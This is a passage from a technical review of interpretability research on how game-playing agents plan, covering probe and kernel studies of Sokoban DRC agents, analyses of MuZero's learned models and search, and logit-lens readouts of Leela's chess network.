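The decoded plans also help explain why the FAR AI agent sometimes walks in circles early in a level. Taufeeque and colleagues compared moves in these circles with moves at the same point in other episodes.

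| Measure of the box plan | During a circle | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score (at the start of the circle) | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in F1 per move | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth in plan length per move | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The agent tends to circle when its plan is poor, and the plan then improves faster than usual. This could be partly because a poor plan has more room to improve. The earlier experiment, in which thinking steps replaced most of the circles, is better evidence that circling serves to gain time.

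### Writing a new plan into the network

Both teams changed these plans to test whether the agents use them. Bush and colleagues made levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to one square at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar length.

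| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the start of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. Random vectors did surprisingly well in some cases, and their success rates for the agent's route had standard deviations of 33 to 38 points across five sets of vectors. Almost any large disturbance on the short route may sometimes drive the agent off it. The clearest result is therefore for the box's route in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked. The 200 levels of each type are only 25 designs, each in eight orientations.

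Taufeeque and colleagues objected to relying on hand-made levels and tested their own interventions on ordinary hard levels. They made the smallest change to the activations $h$ that raises a probe's score for the chosen direction to a set value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p^{\top}h)$$

where $p$ is the probe's vector for that direction. They also set the scores for the other options to zero. On average, changing a box's arrow changed its movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many failures came from arrows that would have led to an obvious dead end, such as a box stuck against a wall. When the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without a dead end, the rate was 82.5%. That measure is generous, but the same test gave only 20.7% for the agent's arrows and 15.1% for a probe that predicts which box will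 move next.

### Channels that store paths

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* describes a simpler way to read the FAR AI agent's plan. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each of which is a map of the board. The team inspected all of them by hand and labelled 59 as *path channels*. In a "box-right" channel, for example, the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right stand out. (Some channels use strongly negative values for this, and many maps are shifted by a square or two.)

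For each direction, some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves 10 to 50. The agent may need to push one box rightward across a square and later push another box down from the same square. The long-term channel can store the later push until the first is over, and then the information passes to the short-term channel.

To test their labels, the team erased what the path channels had stored from the previous move and let the network recompute it from the current board and the other channels. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of path channels, chosen at random, lowered it by 41.3%. Long-term plans therefore depend mainly on the path channels. Directly editing the box-movement channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the box probe.

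### How the network builds a path

A *kernel* is a small block of weights that lets a channel on one square affect a channel on nearby squares. In the FAR AI agent, several kinds of kernel work together to build a path.

Some kernels first detect boxes and targets and place arrows next to them. *Plan-extension kernels* then lengthen these arrows into paths. One kind copies a right arrow to the next square on the right, which extends a path forward from a box, and another copies it to the left, which extends a path backward from a target. The kernels that link different directions to make turns are weaker, so a path normally continues straight until something blocks it. Walls and targets contribute negative values that stop a path from running through them.

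This example, simplified from a case in the paper and using invented numbers, shows how these parts work together. A box (B) has to reach a target (T) three squares to the right and three squares down. There is free space around the area shown, so the agent can get behind the box. The box can go down and then right, or right and then down. Each extension takes one tick, and the box's square starts with both a down arrow and a right arrow.

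```
Tick 0      Tick 1      Tick 2      Later
B . . .     B → . .     B → → ↓     B . . .
. . . .     ↓ . . ↓     ↓ . . ↓     ↓ . . .
. . . ↓     . . . ↓     ↓ . . ↓     ↓ . . .
. . → T     . → → T     → → → T     → → → T
```

At tick 0, the network marks the two possible first pushes and the two possible last ones. At tick 1, each route grows by a square. By tick 2, both routes connect the box to the target, and the network has to select one.

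It chooses through kernels that make the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square. Let $d$ and $r$ be the strengths of the down and right arrows on the box's square, limited to values between 0 and 1. Suppose that at each tick

$$d \leftarrow 2d - r, \qquad r \leftarrow 1.9r - d$$

The down arrow reinforces itself slightly more, as it does in the real network. This is enough to break the tie:

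| Tick | Down, $d$ | Right, $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The box will now go down first. The extension kernels spread this result along both routes, strengthening the chosen one and removing the other. In the paper's own example, the choice at the box's square also took four ticks from when both routes were visible.

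The team confirmed this *winner-takes-all* mechanism by removing the kernels between the down and right channels in a level with two equally good routes, after which both routes stayed active. Such evidence is still missing for Leela, where Cruz found two lines of play but could not establish that they affected each other. If search means comparing several lines, the FAR AI agent does a simple form of it.

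The comparison selects the route whose activation is strongest when it reaches the box. This is usually the shortest route, because shorter paths take less time to connect. To separate length from speed, the team started the network with two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares instead of two, the network chose the shorter one.

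The extension kernels also let the network abandon a path that runs into a wall. The wall's negative value spreads back along the path and weakens the earlier arrows, so another route can replace it. The team tested this by making the negative values near a wall positive. In one level, the network then kept a path that ran through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped the neighbouring arrow from weakening in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The lower figure is partly expected, because negative values in the short-term channels also help choose between routes.

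The account leaves 21 channels without a clear meaning and doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another. The tidy extension patterns are averages over many kernels, and most individual kernels match the ideal pattern only loosely.

### Levels larger than those in training

The FAR AI agent's final output network accepts only a 10×10 board, but its convolutional layers can process any size. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the output network with small probes that read the next move from the last layer. On ordinary medium levels, the probes chose the same move as the original output 77.9% of the time. With no further training, the modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both dimensions. It solved only 221 of 486 levels within the original size, so many of these puzzles would have been difficult for it anyway.

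The agent solved long zigzag corridors on boards up to 15×15, but on larger boards it failed however many thinking steps it had. Later work on the path channels explained why. An arrow's activation fades slightly with each extension, so a long enough path disappears before it is complete. The team multiplied the weights that carry the plan forward by 1.2, and the agent then solved zigzags up to 25×25. This repair is good evidence for the explanation because it changed the weights that the explanation identifies.

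The same change let it solve an enlarged version of the dead-end level at 40×40. (The paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4 for that size, but its appendix shows the plan getting stuck in a loop at 1.4.)

### Could the probes be reading habits?

A critic could accept every probe result and still deny that these agents plan. Sokoban has no randomness and a trained agent behaves consistently, so the agent's future moves follow almost entirely from the current board. A network that relied on rules of thumb, such as pushing each box towards the nearest free target, would need to store where the boxes and targets are. A probe might use that information to predict future moves that the network never predicts.

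The comparison with the raw board only partly answers this, because the raw-board probes received at most a 3×3 area, while the network's activations combine information from the whole board. An untrained DRC would be a stricter comparison, since its activations also combine information from distant squares.

Some of the interventions are weaker evidence of planning than their success rates suggest. Editing the channels that carry the next move to the output changed the agent's action in 99.7% of cases, but that mainly confirms how the output is connected. Even changing the arrow under a box is close to changing the next push. A critic could say that these edits altered a decision without changing any plan.

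Other experiments are harder to explain this way. Bush and colleagues ran their network on levels with no agent in them, so there was no future behaviour for a probe to predict. In their examples, the network still formed routes from boxes to targets, although it sometimes lost them after many steps. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found another. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it updated the plan in three of five examples. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones.

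The path through the wall is even stronger evidence. The FAR AI team changed an intermediate step in the supposed planning process, and the agent made the specific mistake that their account predicts. A network that only stored facts about the board, even facts that let a probe predict the agent's habits, would not be expected to make that mistake. The remaining dispute is mostly about terminology, since a learned procedure for extending and choosing paths could be called either planning or a very elaborate rule of thumb.

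### Where the two teams agree

The two studies are the nearest thing to an independent replication of interpretability findings on a DRC(3,3), though the teams share a member.

| Finding | Cambridge agent | FAR AI agents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each square stores future box moves | Probes, all layers | Probes in one run, channels in five | Agree |
| Changing the box plan changes behaviour | 56–81%, hand-made levels | 49%, or 82.5% with three tries, hard levels | Agree, but the tests differ |
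| Changing the agent's planned route changes behaviour | 90–99% | 7%, or 20.7% with three tries | Apparent conflict |
| The plan improves over ticks | Yes | Yes | Agree |
| Paths grow from both ends | Selected examples | Extension kernels in five runs | Agree, on different evidence |
| The network compares alternative plans | Inferred from changing plans | Doubted in 2024, supported in 2025 | Mostly resolved |
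| Circling improves the plan | — | Yes | Evidence from one team |
| Negative values cause backtracking | Plans change after dead ends | Tested in one run | Mechanism traced in one agent |

The conflict over the agent's own route probably comes from differences between the tests. In the Cambridge levels, the agent was walking to a distant part of the board and had two ways to get there. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their agent at all stages of a level, including when it was pushing a box. At those times, the box plan largely determines where the agent must go. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* gives this explanation for the 53.2% success rate of the agent-movement channels, which is much higher than the probe's. The teams also defined the arrows differently and changed different numbers of squares. Testing the FAR AI agent on levels like the Cambridge ones would show whether any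 real difference remains.

The disagreement about search also arose within the FAR AI work. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. They could not find a stored value for each plan, and the number of thinking steps a level required was only weakly related to how much work it took A*, a standard search algorithm. The competing routes discovered later do provide a choice between plans, but a route's strength is at best a rough substitute for its expected reward.

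A smaller difference is how well the agents handle conflicts between boxes. In several Cambridge examples, the network first sends two boxes to the same target, then reassigns one. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level in which their agent tries indefinitely to put two boxes on one target. Either agent could show both behaviors, because the Cambridge team was illustrating an ability and Taufeeque's team was illustrating a failure.

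The teams may also have edited different parts of the memory. Bush and colleagues probed and edited the stored memory $c$, from which each layer computes its output $h$. In the FAR AI agent, replacing $c$ with its average at the start of each move reduced performance by only 21%, but replacing $h$ in the same way left the agent unable to solve any level. This agent therefore carries its plan between moves mainly in $h$. The Cambridge agent may do the same, because editing $c$ also changes $h$.

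### Other seeds and other layouts

The FAR AI team also examined four more training runs of DRC(3,3). They automatically labelled channels that predicted a particular kind of future move very accurately, then averaged the kernels between the labelled channels. Across all five runs, this method found 21 to 31 box-movement channels and 6 to 8 agent-movement channels. Every run had forward and backward extension kernels. The main text reports the winner-takes-all pattern in all four extra runs, but the detailed appendix reports it in "most networks".

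In the main run, this pattern appeared after about 19 million training steps, less than 1% of the total. The Cambridge agent trained for 13 times as many steps as the pattern took to appear, so its shorter training probably did not prevent it from learning the mechanism.

Changing the architecture shows which findings depend on DRC(3,3)'s layout. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in DRC(1,9), which has one layer and nine ticks per move, and in DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and one tick per move. They also report it in a ResNet that plays Sokoban and in a DRC that plays a small version of Pac-Man.

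Taufeeque and colleagues report results for two other layouts. In DRC(1,1), the box probe's F1 score was 72.3%. The plan was less accurate over long distances, but it still improved with thinking steps, and extra time eliminated about 60% of early circles. In the ResNet, a probe that read every layer scored 84.5%, compared with 63.9% for the best single layer. The ResNet's plan improved through the early and middle layers but, as expected for a network without memory, not from one move to the next.

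Networks with very different architectures therefore seem to store plans, but improving those plans over time requires a network with memory. The path-extension kernels have not been comparably tested outside DRC(3,3). A ResNet could produce a similar plan by a different method, so finding a plan in one is not evidence that it extends paths the same way.

### What probably holds for DeepMind's agent

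| Claim about the original | Best evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It stores future box moves on the board's squares | Six DRC(3,3) runs from two teams, and other layouts | High |
| It improves this plan over successive ticks | Both teams, and the original's own gain from thinking steps | High |
| It extends paths from boxes and targets | Kernels in five runs, matching examples in a sixth | Fairly high |
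| It suppresses rival routes and backtracks with negative values | Suppression in most of five runs, backtracking traced in one | Moderate |
| Particular channels have the same roles | One run's labels | None |

The earlier formula can roughly compare how likely the top claim and the claim about path extension are to hold for the original agent. All six runs stored a plan, which gives a probability of 7/8 that the next run will too. Assuming $w = 0.9$, and a high $b$ of 0.8 because other layouts also store plans, the probability for the original is about 0.87. Path extension appeared in five runs out of five, which gives 6/7. But these runs share one training recipe, and nobody has tested other layouts, so $w$ and $b$ should be lower. With $w = 0.7$ and $b = 0.3$, the probability is about 0.69.

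The extension kernels could carry over to DeepMind's Sokoban agent more literally than anything found in Leela could to AlphaZero, because DeepMind's agent also has 3×3 recurrent kernels that could do the same thing. The kernels that place the first arrows can't carry over as directly, because the FAR AI agent's input has one pixel per square, whereas the original had to recognise boxes and targets from groups of pixels.

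Channel 17 of the middle layer stores downward box pushes in the FAR AI agent's main run, but channel numbers are arbitrary, so we can't infer from this what the original's channel 17 stores. The original might still store directions in individual channels instead of spreading them over many. A ConvLSTM's gates act on each channel separately, which may encourage this arrangement in any DRC.

To strengthen the case for path extension, researchers could train a DRC(3,3) with DeepMind's published picture format, five actions and reward settings, then apply the FAR AI team's automatic labelling method to it. If the same kernels appeared, the remaining differences between the copies and the original would matter much less. Bush and colleagues could also apply the method to the Cambridge agent, whose training setup already differs from the FAR AI agents' setup.

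## The learned models of MuZero and of its open reimplementations

The Sokoban agents learned to plan inside a network with no built-in search. MuZero has a built-in search, but it searches a learned model of the game, so how much the search can help depends on the model's accuracy. DeepMind has published results on how well MuZero plays with more or less search. Outside researchers have trained their own, much smaller MuZero agents and examined their learned models.

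### How MuZero searches without the rules

MuZero's search runs on hidden states $s$, using its representation function $h$, dynamics function $g$ and prediction function $f$. To evaluate the position after two moves, $a^1$ and $a^2$, it starts from the observations $o$ and computes

$$s^0 = h(o), \qquad r^1, s^1 = g(s^0, a^1), \qquad r^2, s^2 = g(s^1, a^2), \qquad \mathbf{p}^2, v^2 = f(s^2)$$

The real board enters this calculation only once, through $o$.

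AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to find the position after each move, to exclude illegal moves and to stop when the game is over. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that MuZero replaces nearly all of this with its network. Its search excludes illegal moves only in the current position. Deeper in the search, the network has to give illegal moves a low probability, which it learns to do because they never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past checkmate, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same result.

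In training, MuZero predicts five moves ahead. For board games, the target for the value is the final result. For Atari games it is

$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

where $u$ is the real reward, $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1, $\nu$ is the search's own estimate of the value, and $n$ is 10. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the hidden states that $g$ produces have no target of their own.

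A short argument shows how little this loss says about the hidden states. Take any invertible function $\varphi$ that scrambles them, and change the three functions to match:

$$h' = \varphi \circ h, \qquad g'(s, a) = \varphi\left(g(\varphi^{-1}(s), a)\right), \qquad f' = f \circ \varphi^{-1}$$

(Here $g$ means only the part that outputs the next state.) Every prediction stays the same, so the errors in policy, value and reward do too. The loss is therefore the same whether the hidden state looks like a board or is scrambled. MuZero may also discard information. If two screens differ only in decoration that never affects the score, the network can give them the same hidden state.

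The architecture encourages a board-like layout more than the loss does. In chess, the hidden state is 256 grids of 8×8 numbers, and $g$ receives each move as marks on its start and end squares. But the numbers on a square don't have to describe the piece there.

### Value equivalence

A model that predicts values correctly without reproducing the world in full is called *value equivalent*. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this idea an exact form. Let $\pi$ be a policy and $v$ a function that assigns a value to every state. The *Bellman update* looks one step ahead:

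$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward for an action chosen by $\pi$ in state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that follows. A learned model has its own version of the update, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. The model is value equivalent for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$ if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

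The larger the two sets, the more the model has to get right. *Proper* value equivalence applies the update infinitely many times, which removes $\mathcal{V}$ from the definition, so the model only has to assign each policy in $\Pi$ its true value.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) shows that minimising a simplified version of MuZero's loss also minimises the model's error under this definition, provided that errors in value are reasonably smooth across states. But the result covers only the policy that plays the training games.

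A model can be value equivalent for an agent's current policy without being accurate enough for search to improve that policy. Suppose an agent always turns left at a fork. A model that is accurate about the left road and inaccurate about the right one is value equivalent for this agent's policy, but it can't show whether the agent should turn right. To guarantee that planning finds the best policy, a model has to be correct for every deterministic policy. The theory therefore doesn't establish whether MuZero's model is accurate enough for search to improve on the moves MuZero already favours.

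### Errors in predicted rewards

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested this on three tasks: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two and 20 on Breakout, so their results depend much less on chance than most in this field. For a sequence of $m$ actions, they measured the gap between the real and the predicted rewards:

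$$\left|\sum_{k=1}^{m} \gamma^{k-1}\left(u_{t+k} - r^k\right)\right|$$

For the actions that MuZero would choose, the error was close to zero over short sequences but grew with every step. It was clearly above zero at the lengths used in training (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had gathered their data.

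The team then measured the error for every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks. The error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose. They also used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies, so a search with an early model could easily miss improvements that the agent later learned.

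Finally, they let the agents plan. To isolate the dynamics function, they removed the value head from the search and estimated each position's value by playing random moves from it inside the learned model. They compared searches guided by the policy head with *free searches*, which start by treating all actions as equally likely.

| Search with the learned model | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
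|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Works to some extent | Fails | Fails |
| Guided by the policy head | Beats the policy head alone | Beats the policy head alone | Does not beat the policy head alone |

The same searches did much better when they used the real game instead of the learned model. He et al. conclude that MuZero's policy head saves time, as in AlphaZero, and also keeps the search on sequences where the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, they confirmed that guided searches followed sequences with smaller model errors than unguided searches did.

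This test is harsher than normal play because the model predicts random moves worst, and the team let them continue for up to 128 steps in Lunar Lander, far beyond the ten steps used in training. With its value head in place, MuZero's search clearly beat the policy head in all three tasks. The experiment therefore shows that the dynamics function is a poor simulator, but not that MuZero's search is ineffective.

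### Turning hidden states back into pictures

*Visualizing MuZero Models*, by de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), is the earliest study of what the hidden states contain. The team trained MuZero on MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car's position and speed fully describe the state of the task, and each hidden state had only four numbers, so the team could plot the hidden states almost in full.

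The states that $h$ produced reflected the car's position and speed quite well, although no part of the loss required this. They were also stretched so that states with similar values lay close together. But when the team started from one observation and used $g$ to predict the rest of the journey, the hidden states moved to a different region from those that $h$ produced for the same journey. MuZero had learned to represent the same situations in two different ways, which its loss permits because it compares only the outputs of $f$ and $g$ from the two kinds of state.

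De Vries and colleagues proposed two extra losses to prevent it. A *consistency* loss penalises differences between the two kinds of hidden state, and a *reconstruction* loss trains an additional network, a decoder, to redraw the observation from the hidden state. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, used both to examine larger games. Their full loss was

$$L = L_{\text{MuZero}} + \lambda_d L_{\text{decoder}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{consistency}}$$

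They trained one main agent for each of five games: Go on a 9×9 board, Gomoku (five in a row on a 15×15 board), Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. The networks were small, with three residual blocks for the board games and two for the Atari games. The agents trained with 16 or 18 simulations per move.

In Go and Gomoku, the decoder redrew the stones accurately after a few hypothetical moves, but some were blurred after 20. Its reconstructions were worse in Atari, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, it couldn't recover the ball even from the state that $h$ computed directly from the screen. In all the games, errors were larger for positions from early in training, which the final agent no longer reached.

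The decoder also gave a rare view inside a search. In a Gomoku example, the decoded boards were clear for legal positions but blurred when the search placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after a win. The blur had little effect on the value estimates, which stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. DeepMind intended the network to handle finished games this way.

### Whether planning corrects the errors

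Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero plays well with an inaccurate model because its search averages many values. They compared the values that the prediction network $f$ gave after repeated use of the dynamics network $g$ with the values it gave when the representation network $h$ encoded the real positions. Averaging over 15 or 30 successive positions made the difference much smaller in Go but had almost no effect in Pong.

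A standard formula explains the contrast. Suppose that the errors in $N$ values have mean $b$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2 + \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

Averaging reduces only the last term. It works in Go if the values are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but it can't remove a constant bias $b$, which the Pong agent seems to have. Planning therefore corrects random errors in the model but not systematic ones.

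The evidence that this happens in a real search is indirect. The team averaged values along the line the players followed, but a search also explores many lines they would not play, and He and colleagues found the largest errors there. A search gives more visits to moves with high values, so it tends to select moves the model overrates, and those errors do not average out to zero. The comparison also took the network's own value of the real position as correct, so it could not reveal mistakes that both values shared.

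Playing strength provides more direct support. In Go and Gomoku, the agents kept improving as the team gave them more simulations. The Pong agent scored almost perfectly with any number of simulations. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, which suggests that the errors had begun to outweigh the benefits of planning.

### DeepMind's own experiments

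Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind reported a similar contrast in the first MuZero paper. Their Go agent trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds. When they extended its searches to ten seconds, it still matched AlphaZero, which searches with the real rules. But across the 57 Atari games, the average score improved only up to about 100 simulations per move and then fell slightly.

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, examined DeepMind's method more closely on eight tasks, usually with ten training runs each. MuZero uses search in three ways: to compute the policy targets for training, to choose moves in the training games, and to choose moves after training. The team trained agents that used search for only some of these purposes, and tested them all without search. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained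 network and 100 is the score of the full MuZero.

| Task | Search for targets only | Search for training moves only | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Median of all eight tasks | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

In most tasks, search helped mainly during training, and the trained policy head could do almost as well without it. Go and Acrobot were the exceptions. Against Pachi, a program of strong amateur standard, the Go agent won 72% of its games with search but only 40% without it.

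Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the real game in trained agents, which raised scores by a median of only about two percentage points. Then they replaced MuZero's search with a *breadth-first* search, which tries every action and ignores the policy head. Performance fell sharply, even when the search used the real game. The cause must therefore have been the value head, which was unreliable for positions that MuZero would not normally reach.

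Hamrick and colleagues trained their own networks instead of using those from the first MuZero paper. For Ms. Pac-Man, they trained for 150,000 steps instead of a million, and their agents had a median score of about 45,000, compared with 243,000 for the original. Even with DeepMind's most detailed study of MuZero, readers therefore have to infer how the original works from smaller agents.

### Where the inside and outside results agree

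| Result | DeepMind's evidence | Outside evidence | Same measurement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer searches keep helping in Go | 19×19 board | 9×9 board | Yes, playing strength |
| Very long searches stop helping in many Atari games | Average of 57 games | Two of three games | Yes, game scores |
| The model's errors grow with each step | Inferred from scores that fall with longer searches | Errors in rewards, values and decoded pictures | No |
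| Search needs guidance from the policy head | Breadth-first search fails | Free search fails in two of three tasks | Partly |
| The real game would be a better basis for search | A gain of about two points | A large gain | No |

The results in the last row appear to conflict because the two teams changed different things. Hamrick and colleagues kept the value head, so their searches could stop after a few steps and rely on its estimate. In the other study, He and colleagues removed the value head, which made the outcome depend almost entirely on the dynamics function. Keeping the value head is closer to how MuZero plays, but removing it is better for judging the learned model itself.

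Unguided search failed in He's experiment because the learned model was wrong about unlikely moves, and in Hamrick's because the value head was wrong about them. These results suggest that every learned part of MuZero is least reliable away from the agent's usual play. This is the finding most likely to hold for the original, because it appears in several different tasks and because MuZero's loss does not train the network on moves the agent never makes.

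Far less agreement can be shown on what the hidden states contain. DeepMind's two papers concentrate on performance, so there is no published study of the original's hidden states to compare with the outside studies.

### Differences that could mislead

The three Go agents give an idea of the difference in scale.

| | Original MuZero | Hamrick and colleagues | Guei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
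| Board | 19×19 | 9×9 | 9×9 |
| Residual blocks in the dynamics function | 16 | 6 | 3 |
| Simulations per move in training | 800 | 150 | 16 |
| Training steps | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Hypothetical moves per training example | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Added losses | None | None | Reconstruction |

The original MuZero sampled about two billion training examples for each board game ($10^6$ steps with batches of 2,048), while Guei's agents sampled about 31 million. In Atari, the original trained on 20 billion frames. Guei's Ms. Pac-Man agent scored about 4,500, less than the 6,950 of DeepMind's human tester, so studying it can't show how MuZero plays at a superhuman level with an inaccurate model. Small, briefly trained copies probably exaggerate the original's errors on ordinary lines of play.

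On unusual lines of play, the bias could go the other way. He et al. found that the model tended to make larger errors on actions the policy was unlikely to take. This link seemed to grow clearer with more training, perhaps because a settled policy tries fewer alternatives. The original MuZero trained for much longer, so its model could be very accurate on the lines its policy usually plays and still poor elsewhere.

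Longer searches look further ahead. In Guei's Go agent, 400 simulations reached an average depth of about 15 moves, three times the five moves that the network was trained to predict. The original MuZero uses 800 simulations in board games and probably depends even more on hidden states many moves ahead. Tests of a copy that runs only a few simulations would therefore understate how much errors in those states matter to the original. MuZero's success with ten-second searches in Go suggests that these errors do little harm in that game.

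**Steps unrolled in training.** The Cart Pole and Lunar Lander agents in He's study were trained with the model unrolled for ten steps, twice as many as in the original MuZero. This should make their models more accurate many steps ahead than a five-step model of the same task, so this difference is more likely to make the study understate the original's errors than exaggerate them.

The added reconstruction loss rewards the network for keeping the whole picture in its hidden state, which the original's loss does not. A clear decoded board is therefore weak evidence that the original's hidden states contain one. In Guei's comparisons, the decoded Breakout pictures were mostly wrong when the reconstruction loss's weight, $\lambda_d$, was 15 or less and much better at 25 or more. The consistency loss also made them clearer. The decoded Go boards were clear at every weight from 0.1 to 2, apart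 from some misplaced stones at the lower weights, so Go agents may keep the board even without the reconstruction loss.

Hamrick and colleagues found that adding a reconstruction loss on five tasks made little difference to final performance, and Guei and colleagues later found the same. However, equal playing strength is weak evidence that two networks store the same information.

Guei and colleagues also trained a Go agent with neither the decoder nor a consistency loss, which makes a better test possible. Researchers could freeze this ordinary MuZero network and train decoders on its hidden states, with a separate decoder for each number of hypothetical moves in case $g$ uses a different code from $h$, as it did in MountainCar. If these decoders also redrew the board, the result would be much more likely to hold for the original.

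**Choice of games.** A 9×9 Go board has 81 points instead of 361, and captures and fights affect fewer stones. This makes the model's task easier and could make the copies look more accurate than the original. Their small networks bias the comparison the other way, and the net effect is unknown. Cart Pole and Lunar Lander differ even more from full-size board games, because they have no opponent and give rewards throughout. He et al.'s measure of error would need changes to work in chess, since MuZero predicts no rewards there.

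None of the four studies that trained new agents included chess or shogi, so they provide no direct evidence about the original's model of either game. Outsiders could train a MuZero copy on chess and test how well its model follows the rules without using a decoder. After $k$ hypothetical moves, they would add up the probability that the policy output gives to illegal moves:

$$I_k = \sum_{a\ \text{illegal}} p^k(a)$$

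If $I_k$ stays low, the hidden state still contains much of what determines which moves are legal. The test should include legal moves that the agent would almost never choose, because on familiar lines the network could avoid illegal moves by repeating common patterns of play. The test needs no added training loss, so it would examine the same kind of hidden state as the original's.

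## What the agents aim at, and whether that carries over

Knowing how an agent plans does not settle what its plans are for. Two MuZero copies could have equally accurate models of a game and still favour different kinds of win. Claims about goals therefore need their own evidence, and the word "goal" covers three different things in this research:

- The *trained objective* is the reward or result that training optimises, such as winning at chess or getting every box onto a target.
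- A *plan target* is an intermediate aim within a plan, such as the next square for a box.
- A *learned preference* is a tendency to favour some moves or outcomes, even where the trained objective favours others.

DeepMind published the trained objectives of all three originals, so nobody has to infer them from copies. Bush and colleagues decoded plan targets from their Sokoban agent, and Jenner and colleagues traced them in Leela when they found information about a later move. Neither team tested for a preference that conflicts with the reward. The best evidence of such a preference comes from Sandmann and colleagues, who found that Leela's T82 network often has the right move partway through its computation and then plays a different one.

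### Reading a move from every layer

Their method, a *logit lens*, passes a middle layer's activations to the policy head as if the later layers had nothing to add. Each of T82's layers has an attention step, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. Both steps update the activations $h$ by

$$h \leftarrow \operatorname{LayerNorm}(a h + F(h))$$

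where $F$ is the step's own contribution, $a$ is a constant and LayerNorm rescales the result to a standard average and spread. To read out layer $k$, Sandmann and colleagues set $F$ to zero in every later layer but kept the rescaling, because the policy head learned to work with rescaled activations.

The readouts play recognisable chess. In a tournament between the readouts from T82's layers, numbered 0 to 14, the rating rose from 609 at layer 0 to 993 at layer 5. It reached only 1,082 by layer 10, then climbed to 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network.

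In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a rook on g4. The sacrifice has a probability of 88% at layer 10 and 61% at layer 13, but only 12% in the final output, which favours a rook check that gives up no material. In the 8,648 missed puzzles described earlier, T82 overrides a correct solution in the same way.

Some of these early solutions could be luck, because the first layers favour captures and checks, and 78% of the correct moves are captures and 77% are checks. To find out how often look-ahead was responsible, the team took 2,068 puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and still had the correct move ranked first at layer 13. In each, they cut the link in attention head L12H12 that carries information from the third move's square to the first's. The correct move was no longer ranked first in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 5.8% when they cut the strongest other link in the same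 head. Cutting a similar link in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. Both cuts give lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. Look-ahead therefore produces many of the overridden solutions, though possibly not most of them.

### What the last layers favour

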